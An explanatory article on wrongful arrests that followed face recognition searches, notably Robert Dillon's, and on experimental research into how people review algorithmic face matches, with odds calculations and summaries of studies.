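O'Connell called Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon remembers O'Connell saying he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the surveillance video and was convinced that Dillon was the man. Dillon answered that he lived in Fort Myers, had only driven past the exit for Jacksonville Beach, and had a skin cancer scar from his hairline to his nose. He said he would cooperate if local police came to his home. Dillon's lawyers say O'Connell never noted the call in the case file.

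The scar might not have been conclusive, since a blurred and shadowed face may not show one. But if the pictures were too unclear to show a large scar, they were also a poor basis for telling two similar men apart.

The restaurant's manager had given O'Connell better information five weeks earlier. She had seen the man several times before and called him a regular customer. When O'Connell came back later in November, she said the man had not returned since the incident, which was unusual for him. A local man who had noticed the police would have had good reason to stay away.

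The footage also showed the man collecting food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through the McDonald's app. Such an order would normally leave a payment record, phone number or email address, which could have led police to him without anyone comparing faces. Dillon's lawyers believe police never asked for these records or looked for clearer footage of the man's earlier visits.

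O'Connell requested one check that could have weakened the case against Dillon. In January 2024 he asked for any automatic number plate reader records of Dillon's two vehicles between 1 and 3 November. An analyst found none in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach. This made it less likely that Dillon had made the trip but did not clear him, because cameras do not cover every road and he could have travelled in somebody else's car.

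### How a face search contaminates a lineup

On 10 January, two days before the analyst ran the plate search, another officer showed the manager six photographs. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". More than two months had passed since the incident. She had been busy that night and had not seen or heard everything the man did and said to the girl. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

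A lineup normally protects an innocent suspect by placing him among fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If a lineup has six faces that all resemble the culprit about equally, a witness who is guessing will pick a filler five times out of six, and the police will know she is wrong. The protection fails if the suspect looks more like the culprit than the fillers do.

A face search tends to lead to a lineup in which the candidate looks more like the culprit than the fillers do. The program returns the candidate because he resembles the culprit, and the police then pick fillers who resemble the candidate. A filler can share the candidate's beard, age and hair without sharing whatever made the candidate look like the culprit.

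Suppose each face is a point in a space with many dimensions, where distance measures difference in appearance. The innocent candidate is 1 unit from the culprit, and each filler is 1 unit from the candidate in some unrelated direction. A typical filler is then about 1.4 units from the culprit, by Pythagoras's theorem (√(1² + 1²)). The candidate is the closest of the six to the culprit, so a witness who chooses the face nearest to her memory will choose him, even though he is innocent and the fillers look very much like him.

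Dillon's lawyers conclude that the manager's choice "merely repeated" the match rather than corroborating it. The experimental evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because the students tested by Argueta and colleagues still picked the right man 2.7 times as often as the top lookalike from about 24,000 images. Their choices therefore had some value as evidence. But FACES had about 1,600 times as many images, and a closer lookalike from a gallery that size would make a witness's choice weaker evidence.

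The officer probably made this worse by showing the photographs one at a time and then all together, which let the manager compare the six men and pick the best likeness. In the warrant application, O'Connell described the lineup as "sequential" and did not mention the second viewing.

Her identification was also hard to reconcile with her own account. She said she could recognise the man because he came in often, but someone who did so was very unlikely to live 300 miles away. If he didn't come in often, there was less reason to trust her choice of photograph.

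A police officer's opinion is open to the same objection as a witness's. In two of the other cases that Dillon's lawyers list, those of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, the visual confirmation came from an officer rather than a lineup.

### What the judge did not know

The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant through the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor. A judge signed it the next day.

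The application reported the "93% match" and noted that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". This made one resemblance look like two separate findings. According to Dillon's lawyers, O'Connell left out the plate-reader result, the manager's description of a regular customer, the distance to Dillon's home, and Dillon's denial.

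American judges may issue an arrest warrant only if there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Much of Dillon's lawsuit therefore depends on whether a judge who knew the missing facts would still have signed. The odds method from the opening section gives a rough idea of how much they mattered:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the suspect is the culprit |
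|---|---|---|
| First-ranked candidate in the earlier example | – | 47.5% |
| Witness picks him from a lineup | 2.7 | 71% |
| Plate readers find no trace of his vehicles | 0.3 | 42% |
| The culprit is a regular, and the suspect lives 300 miles away | 0.03 | 2% |

The last two ratios rest on assumptions. The plate-reader ratio assumes that the cameras would record a visitor's car 70% of the time, and the last assumes that 1% of the restaurant's regular customers live that far away, compared with a third of the people in a statewide gallery. Different assumptions would change the answer, but the case would be strong only if the distance counted for far less. The judge saw the evidence in the first two rows but none from the last two.

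A sheriff's deputy from Dillon's own county arrested him at home on 26 August, in front of his wife. Dillon said he had not left Fort Myers in two years. "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville," the deputy replied. Dillon spent the night in custody, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to post bail. He could not work for about a month.

Prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October. Dillon had sent them text messages indicating he had worked a normal day on the date of the crime, according to a local news report cited in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. O'Connell could have asked him for the same messages during their phone call, eight months before the arrest.

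### How the police answered

Jacksonville Beach police said they submit every warrant request to the State Attorney's Office and the decision to go ahead is "solely" that office's. This is a weak defence if prosecutors relied on an application that left out the evidence in Dillon's favour.

The Pinellas sheriff's office, which runs FACES, blamed the arresting force. In a statement in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), it denied failing to train officers and insisted that face recognition results are "never matches". It also said the officer had been wrong to find probable cause solely because a photograph appeared among the results. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, had similarly said he would probably "kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause. His office declined to comment on the lawsuit,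 as did the City of Jacksonville Beach when News From The States asked.

Both sheriffs condemned making an arrest on a face search alone, but O'Connell also had a lineup. Under his department's written policy, search results were "strictly investigative leads" and officers were to act on the agency's "own identity determination". The policy did not specify what that determination required, so an officer could believe that a lineup was enough. Detroit and Indiana have removed this ambiguity by forbidding arrests based only on a face search followed by a lineup.

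Waters's own office made an arrest on the same two kinds of evidence in March 2026. Its staff described Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, as an "85% match" for a car thief, and the victim then picked him from a lineup. Dillon's lawyers say the office took no other investigative step. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail. He went free after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*.

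### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake card

The search that led police to Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, involved a further mistake, because the photograph they searched with may not have shown the criminal. In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and forged identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the forged cards through Clearview AI's software, which returned a photograph of Lipps from social media.

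West Fargo police passed the lead to Fargo, where Detective Lucas Heck obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps's arrest. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the bank's surveillance pictures. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, he pointed out that the person who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it.

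Zibolski's explanation means the match may have been correct, although press reports call it false. If the forger had copied a real photograph of Lipps, the software would have identified her face correctly even though she was innocent. In that case, a better algorithm would not have prevented the error, but comparing Lipps with the woman in the surveillance pictures might have. Her lawyers say the two differ in features, build and tattoos.

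Police arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee before officers took her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges. Her lawyer then produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The detective, prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and she went free around Christmas Eve. She had spent about 163 days in custody, which most reports round up to six months. The face search may not account for all of that time. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, court records indicate that part of her time in custody in Tennessee also concerned unrelated probation violations.

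Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. Her lawyers say she had never been to North Dakota, no bank employee identified her, and only the search connected her to the thefts, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. They also allege that a West Fargo investigator considered the same lead and did not seek a warrant. If that is correct, Heck and the West Fargo investigator made opposite decisions based on the same search result.

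Fargo and Heck deny violating Lipps's rights. In their answer to the lawsuit, summarised in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they emphasise that other agencies ran the searches. They say investigators used face recognition alongside other methods, and they deny that Heck presented her as positively identified or that he did no further work on the lead. They also claim several kinds of immunity, including qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

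The city admits that its police had no written policy on face recognition and that it gave officers no in-house training in it. This weakens its emphasis on other agencies, because a force that relies on another's searches still has to understand the results. Fargo's detectives misunderstood even which picture West Fargo had searched for. Fargo has since stopped using West Fargo's results and added further oversight of face recognition leads. By 2 December 2026, the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

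### Alvi Choudhury's ten hours in custody

A wrongful arrest in England ended much sooner because officers compared the man with the image. This account also gives only one side, as it comes from Iain Gould, the solicitor representing Alvi Choudhury in a civil claim against the police. According to Gould's *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Thames Valley Police matched Choudhury to an image of a burglar in Milton Keynes and asked Hampshire Police to arrest him in Southampton, about 100 miles away. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. He spent almost ten hours in custody before his release.

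Choudhury had no convictions, and his photograph was in the Police National Database only because he had been wrongly arrested more than four years before the burglary. Mayfield's fingerprints were in the FBI's file because of a charge that did not lead to a conviction. People with such records can be wrongly matched in any later search, including another search for the same suspect. If police searched again for the man in the McDonald's, the program might well return Dillon again, since neither man's face has changed much.

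Gould also thinks that Choudhury's ethnicity and age made a false match more likely. He cites British test results, published in December 2025, in which the false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men, and 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76. These results cannot establish why the system selected Choudhury. Gould puts more of the blame on the officers, who he thinks noticed that both men were Asian and overlooked the differences between them.

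In all three cases, one police force identified the suspect and another made the arrest. The arresting officers had little reason to question the identification, and the investigators had not met the suspect. If police had interviewed Choudhury before arresting him, he probably would not have spent ten hours in a cell.

### Fifteen known cases and no error rate

As of July 2026, Dillon's lawyers counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* gives the ACLU's figure as at least 14. The complaint names 14 people, including Dillon. The ACLU's list of states with known cases includes Nevada, where none of those 14 cases happened, so the fifteenth probably happened there.

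| Person arrested | Force that sought or made the arrest | Arrest | First public report | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Feb 2019 | Dec 2020 | 22 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | 12 |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | Jan 2020 | June 2020 | 5 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | June 2021 | Apr 2026 | 58 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St Louis | Aug 2021 | Jan 2025 | 41 |
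| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | Mar 2022 | Feb 2023 | 11 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Louisiana | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | 2 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | Feb 2023 | Aug 2023 | 6 |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach | Aug 2024 | July 2025 | 11 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | Oct 2024 | Jan 2026 | 15 |
| Trevis Williams | New York | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 | 4 |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo | July 2025 | Mar 2026 | 8 |
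| Beau Burgess | Orlando | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | 6 |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville | Mar 2026 | June 2026 | 3 |

Fifteen wrongful arrests in seven years is a small number for a country the size of the United States, but the list can't be used to calculate an error rate because it doesn't include a total for comparison, such as the number of arrests police made after a face search. Fifteen would be 1% of 1,500 arrests but only 0.01% of 150,000. Even with a total, the rate would measure police work as a whole and not the software, because a false match that an officer correctly rejects never leads to an arrest.

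The count of wrongful arrests is incomplete too. Seven of the 14 named cases took 11 months or longer to become public. By the end of 2022, police had made seven of the arrests, but the public knew of only three. Recent years will therefore look safer than they were until more cases become public, and nobody can tell from the list whether wrongful arrests are becoming more common.

The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Dillon had text messages, Lipps had bank records and Richardson had timesheets, and all three lived hundreds of miles from the crime. Living far from the crime may be common among people who are falsely matched, since a lookalike from a statewide or national gallery could live anywhere, but it also makes innocence easier to prove. Someone who lived a mile away and spent the evening at home alone would have much more trouble persuading a prosecutor to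 drop the charge, and might never appear on the list.

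## Experiments on people who check face matches

Psychologists can directly measure how often operators notice that a match is false, which cannot be determined from the known wrongful arrests. They show people pairs of photographs, ask whether each pair shows one person or two, and compare the answers with the known identities.

Matching unfamiliar faces is hard. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) gives an average error rate of 10–30% on standard tests. Individual accuracy ranges from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect.

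### Poor discrimination and a low bar

A reviewer might accept a false match because the two faces look the same to her, or because she sees some differences but doesn't require much similarity to say "same person". Psychologists separate these explanations with signal detection theory, which assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of similarity and that she says "same person" whenever the impression is strong enough. The level she requires is her response criterion, or c. Two photographs of one person usually give a stronger impression than photographs of two strangers, but the ranges overlap. Sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions for these two kinds of pairs, measured in standard deviations.

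Researchers calculate both numbers from the share of true pairs that a reviewer accepts (H) and the share of false pairs that she accepts (F):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell true pairs from false ones. A positive c means that she is reluctant to say "same person", and a negative c means that she says it readily. Consider three imaginary reviewers:

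| Reviewer | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Carla | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

Ben and Carla accept the same number of false pairs. Ben distinguishes faces as well as Anna does, and could get her results by requiring more similarity before he accepts a pair. If Carla became strict enough to accept only 16% of false pairs, she would also reject half of the true ones. She needs clearer photographs or more skill at telling faces apart, and a warning to be careful would not give her either.

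### Closer lookalikes fool more people

Edakoth and colleagues tested whether people can catch the false matches that modern software makes. They ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would falsely match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of strangers. These thresholds marked off three bands of increasingly similar strangers, and they took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band.

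They then asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge 12 pairs each, nine of them false matches and three true. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's verdict or score. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the least similar band and 21% in the most similar, and d' fell from 1.81 to 1.24. The paper's discussion describes a detection rate that "dropped by more than half", but in its own figures the rate fell from about 91.5% to 79%, while the share of false matches that people missed more than doubled.

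The criterion also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18, which Edakoth and colleagues interpret as less caution about the most similar pairs. That interpretation is doubtful, because the pairs came in random order and nobody knew which band a pair belonged to. The calculation also uses the same true pairs for every band, so H is fixed and any increase in F lowers c by half as much as it lowers d', which is what happened here. The simpler explanation is that the strangers in the highest band looked more alike.

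Software and people give partly similar ratings of how alike two faces are. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found a correlation of about 0.5 between these ratings for pairs of photographs of the same person. The correlation was weaker for photographs of different people, though the study had only 16 such pairs. A stricter threshold for declaring a match therefore tends to remove the false matches that a person would have rejected anyway.

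The four algorithms also differed in how well people could catch their mistakes. In the highest band, the published values of d' and c imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. Each figure comes from only three pairs of faces, so one pair that fooled many volunteers could account for much of the difference. If the difference is real, ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal it to a buyer, because they leave out the person who reviews the results.

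### Why a stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors

Reviewers miss a larger share of false matches when the threshold is strict, but they have far fewer to catch. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between different people. At a threshold that allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons, it reports 1,000 false matches. About 900 fall in the lowest of the three bands, 90 in the middle, 9 in the highest and one above all three. At the error rates Edakoth and colleagues measured, reviewers would accept about 88 of the 1,000. At a threshold of one per 100,000, the system reports only 10, and reviewers would accept two or three.

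These numbers are probably too high for both thresholds, because the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band. The comparison also leaves out the extra true matches that the system misses at the stricter threshold, which reviewers never see.

Police who search without a threshold don't get this benefit, because they receive a full list of candidates every time. In a search of 10 million strangers, the highest-scoring wrong candidate will typically have a score that only about one comparison in 10 million reaches. That score is above the experiment's highest band, which stopped at one in a million. Edakoth and colleagues expected people to do even worse at such scores, but had too few photographs to test this.

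### What the machine's answer does to the reviewer

An operator usually knows that the system has reported a match before looking at the faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested how this knowledge affects decisions by adding labels to pairs of faces that supposedly came from a recognition system. The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest, according to Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. People did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

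Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels drew people's attention away from the faces. If so, d' should fall when a label is present. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed 343, excluding those who misjudged photographs of famous faces. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" on half the pairs and "different people" on the rest, with labels unrelated to the correct answers.

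| What the volunteer saw | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |

The labels mainly changed the criterion. People who saw "same person" needed less similarity to agree, so they were more like Ben than Carla. The differences in d' were small enough to be due to chance, although a slight loss of discrimination remains possible. An operator can therefore study the faces as carefully as before and still be more likely to accept a false match.

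Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. The stated source made no difference, although volunteers more often said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). In Robert Dillon's case, the detective heard about the program's "93% match" from a sergeant in another force. The experiment suggests that the sergeant's word could have influenced him as much as the program's output.

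The effect was moderate, however. The "same person" label raised wrong acceptances from 19% to 25%, so roughly three-quarters of the errors made with the label would have occurred without it. Hiding the automated result would prevent some errors, but reviewers would still find the faces hard to compare.

The algorithm's label influences people more when part of the face is hidden. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 150 people and added digital masks to some of the photographs. When both faces were uncovered, people accepted 16% of false pairs labelled "different people" and 21% of those labelled "same person". When one face was masked, they accepted 13% and 33% respectively. The masks reduced people's accuracy but not their confidence.

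In a second experiment, with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and others that it was right 95% of the time. Making people aware of possible errors reduced the extra influence that the masks had created. A sergeant who passes on a match without saying that it may be wrong leaves out information that could help the recipient resist its influence.

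### When assistance improves accuracy

Howard and colleagues' labels carried no information, so following them could not help. Real systems are usually right on good photographs, and people who see a system's answers make fewer mistakes overall. Carragher and colleagues and Hua and colleagues showed participants answers from simulated systems that rarely made errors, and told them how accurate the systems were.

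| Experiment | Participants | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and colleagues, reanalysis of earlier data | 101 | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues, new experiment | 160 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

In all three experiments, a participant who copied all of the system's answers would have done better than the average participant who used it as an aid. Participants overruled many of its correct answers and failed to correct many of its mistakes.

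In Carragher and colleagues' new experiment, people who said they trusted the system typically improved by 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 people who said they didn't. Participants' confidence in their own ability with faces did not predict their accuracy.

Trusting the system helped because it was right about 95% of the pairs, and half of all the pairs showed the same person. This does not mean that police should trust face searches more. In the earlier example of a search among 10 million records, the first candidate was the culprit only 47.5% of the time, so a detective who always trusted that candidate would be wrong more often than right, even with excellent software.

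People and software can do better together if neither influences the other. Barragan and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging an algorithm's similarity scores with people's independent ratings improved accuracy. An operator who has already seen the algorithm's answer cannot give an independent rating.

### Time pressure and rare mismatches

Hua and colleagues showed participants each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the system's verdict and then answered again without another look at the faces. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs shown for 2 seconds and 14.8% of pairs shown for 10 seconds. The system improved their accuracy most when they had the least time, because their first answers contained more mistakes.

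The system's verdict made people less accurate on the pairs it got wrong. The share of correct answers fell by 44% under the 2-second time limit, 45% under the 5-second limit and 31% under the 10-second limit. The differences between limits could be due to chance, since the system made only two errors under each. People's uncertainty had a clearer effect. When the system was wrong, people who had described their first answer as a guess switched from right to wrong 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for people who had said "definitely".

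An analyst with a crime-scene image normally has more than 10 seconds and can look at it again, so these results apply better to a border officer or to someone answering a live alert. The finding about uncertainty may apply more widely, because an analyst with a bad image has good reason to doubt his own judgement, and the system's answer then influences him more.

People's expectations also affect how many mismatches they miss. Most standard tests use equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs, but at a border nearly everyone carries their own passport. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

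Mueller and colleagues tested people on 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of them mismatches, with help from a real algorithm that got every pair right. They showed 54 people the algorithm's similarity score and the threshold, and another 56 people only the verdict "match" or "mismatch". Both forms of help improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches (d') by about the same amount, but nobody reached the algorithm's perfect score. People who saw only the verdict became readier to say "match", mostly early in the test. People who saw scores were more careful when a score was close to the threshold.

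Most names on a candidate list from a police search are wrong, and sometimes all of them are. Police officers who understood this would be more sceptical than passport officers. But they may never learn that a lead was false if the investigation moves on or another force makes the arrest. They could then come to expect most leads to be right, and make the same mistakes as people who rarely see a mismatch.

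### Candidate lists and professional reviewers

Choosing from a list is harder than judging one pair. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists produced by a system that screens passport applications for fraud. According to *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, the Australian Passport Office compares each applicant's photograph with existing passport photographs, and its staff check the closest matches for anyone who already has a passport under another name. In the version of the test described in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, the list contains eight faces, and the person being searched for is among them half the time.

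Participants gave wrong answers on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Trained facial examiners, whose job is to compare faces in detail, do better, but Stewart and Kukucka put their average error rate in simulated face searches at around 30%, with large differences between individuals. Not all of these errors would endanger an innocent person, because overlooking the right face also counts as an error.

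*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier experiment in which passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was not related to how long they had done the job or how much training they had received.

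The evidence on training is mixed. Carragher and colleagues describe the ability to match faces as rather resistant to training, while Edakoth and colleagues cite a study in which novices improved after being told to compare particular features. Examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability with faces, reliably outperform the public. But people who are good with faces may be more likely to become examiners, so the examiners' results don't show that a training course would turn an ordinary officer into one. A force could instead test its staff and give the work to those who do well, since experience and confidence are poor guides to ability.

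### Faces with very few pixels

The photographs in most of these experiments were much clearer than the stills police often have. Merino and colleagues paired good photographs with images they had shrunk until the pupils were only 5 to 30 pixels apart. They showed 320 such pairs to 100 untrained people, with up to 15 seconds for each pair.

| Distance between the pupils | People: correct answers | People: certainty | Software: correct answers |
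|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 pixels | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 pixels | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 pixels | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 pixels | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Between 30 and 10 pixels, accuracy dropped by more than 15 percentage points, but certainty fell by only about two. Certainty is an average that counts a plain "yes" or "no" as 100%, "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. People also answered faster when the image was worse. Merino and colleagues suggest that participants relied on general resemblance because there were no fine details to examine.

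The lowest accuracy figures apparently count "unsure" as a wrong answer. Some participants sensibly declined to decide, so a score of 35.9% does not show that the group did worse than chance.

At image resolutions down to 10 pixels, people were far less accurate than the software whose matches they would check. Their review would therefore add little, but that does not make the software safe to use alone. Merino and colleagues set it to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons. If that rate held in the search that led to Robert Williams, comparing against the gallery of 49 million images would produce about 4,900 false matches.

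Trained experts also struggle with poor images. Merino and colleagues summarise an experiment by Norell and others in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance stills. They were right on 94–99% of the best-quality pairs but only 45–54% of the worst. Expertise therefore helps most when the image contains enough detail.

### Random scores and invented criminal records

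Many systems show a similarity score or personal details beside each candidate. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of both on 149 online participants. The participants compared real surveillance images of suspects with photos of three similar-looking, presumably innocent men found through a web image search.

In one task, the researchers randomly assigned three candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.21 for the candidate with the highest score, 3.58 for the middle one and 3.20 for the lowest. About 74% of participants chose one of the three as the robber, although they could have answered "none of them".

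In the other task, the researchers told participants that one man had convictions for similar crimes, another was already in prison when the robbery took place, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Again, they assigned the details to the faces at random. Participants gave the man with the convictions the highest similarity ratings and chose him most often.

A participant who ruled out the prisoner was reasoning well, because a man in prison could not have committed the robbery. But imprisonment does not change a man's face, so it should not affect how similar he looks. The criminal record deserved less weight than it received, because everyone in a gallery of booking photographs has been arrested before, and a previous arrest does little to distinguish one candidate from another.

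The distortion also leads to double counting. If an analyst reports both a score of 98 and his own opinion that the faces look alike, the score may have influenced his opinion.

This result seems to conflict with Mueller and colleagues' advice to show reviewers the score. But Mueller and colleagues used scores from a very accurate algorithm and told participants the threshold, so participants could see which verdicts were close calls. A reviewer who sees only "93%" can't tell whether a match is a close call, because they don't know the threshold or the other candidates' scores.

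A peer reviewer of Stewart and Kukucka's paper objected that the participants had no training, whereas examiners tend to be more cautious and make fewer confident errors. The reviewer also objected that the culprit was never among the candidates, although in real investigations the culprit often is. But every choice is wrong when the culprit is absent, so this is the right situation for studying how innocent people become suspects. The participants may also have been inattentive. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when the researchers asked them to judge six statements about the candidates, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis. People who search for a burglar as part of their job would probably read the screen more carefully, which could make them either better at comparing the faces or more responsive to the details shown beside the faces.

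### How far the results apply to police work

Police have some advantages over the volunteers. They can spend hours on a comparison, ask a trained examiner and obtain better footage. They also know that a mistake could put an innocent person in jail, which was not a risk in these experiments. Knowing this might make them stricter about accepting a match, but pressure to solve a serious crime could make them less strict.

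The volunteers were untrained, but they may still be a fair stand-in for many of the officers who receive a match, though not for specialist examiners. Stewart and Kukucka report that many American agencies do not require training in face recognition, and few of their users have had any. Fargo's police had not trained their own users before Angela Lipps's arrest.

Other differences suggest that police would do worse. Their images are often poorer, their galleries are thousands of times larger than the one Edakoth and colleagues used, and they usually know the machine's result and something about the suspect. No experiment here tested working detectives under all of these conditions, so the error rates don't estimate how often police accept a false match.

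The experiments give a rough idea of how strongly a reviewer's agreement supports a match. The likelihood ratio for that agreement is the share of true pairs that reviewers accept divided by the share of false pairs they accept. The last column uses each ratio to update the 47.5% chance that the first-ranked candidate from the earlier example is the culprit.

| Conditions in which a reviewer says "same person" | Likelihood ratio | A candidate at 47.5% rises to |
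|---|---|---|
| Least similar band, no label (Edakoth and colleagues) | 7.9 | 88% |
| Most similar band, no label (Edakoth and colleagues) | 3.2 | 74% |
| Reviewer has seen "same person" (Howard and colleagues) | 2.9 | 72% |
| One face masked, reviewer has seen "same person" (Barragan and colleagues) | 1.8 | 62% |

The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. A skilled examiner with a clear photograph would have a higher ratio, and an officer looking at a face with 10 pixels between the pupils would have a lower one. An ordinary reviewer judging a close lookalike has a ratio of about 3, similar to the 2.7 for a witness who picks the candidate from a lineup of lookalikes. These two ratios cannot simply be multiplied, because a resemblance that fools the reviewer is likely to fool the witness too.

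## Alerts that police act on within minutes

Police in Jacksonville Beach had Robert Dillon's name for more than seven months before they applied for a warrant, ample time to check it. Officers responding to a live alert must decide what to do while the person is walking past, driving away or, they may believe, holding a gun.

The four systems described here produce such alerts in different ways, and each has made at least one documented mistake. London's Metropolitan Police scans the faces of passers-by to find wanted people. San Francisco police used a camera that read number plates to find stolen vehicles. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software that searches camera footage for guns. US immigration officers identify people with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

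| Person stopped | What the alert meant | Who checked it | Time to check | What officers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaun Thompson, London | His face resembled a wanted man's | Officers near the camera | While he walked past | Questioned him and threatened arrest |
| Denise Green, San Francisco | Her plate number belonged to a stolen vehicle | A dispatcher looked up the number, but nobody read the plate | Until police stopped her car | Handcuffed her at gunpoint |
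| Taki Allen, Baltimore County | He might have a gun | Three safety officials, who cancelled the alert | Police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation | Handcuffed him at gunpoint |
| Unnamed woman, Oregon | Two scans of her face gave two names | The agent who scanned her | No obvious limit, as she was already in custody | Kept her in detention |

### London's live face cameras

Before using the cameras, London officers load a watchlist of people whom the police or courts are looking for, according to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The average watchlist had 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025.

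When the software gives an alert, trained officers compare the two photographs and decide whether the match is plausible. Under the force's policy, they will normally speak to the person, but an alert alone is not sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone. They should make further enquiries first, or as soon as they can afterwards if the person's behaviour forces them to act at once.

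Police argue that a high threshold and an officer's check keep mistakes rare. Metropolitan Police commissioner Sir Mark Rowley said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that more than three million faces had passed the cameras in the previous year, with only 12 false alerts. None of the false alerts in the force's latest annual report led to an arrest, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

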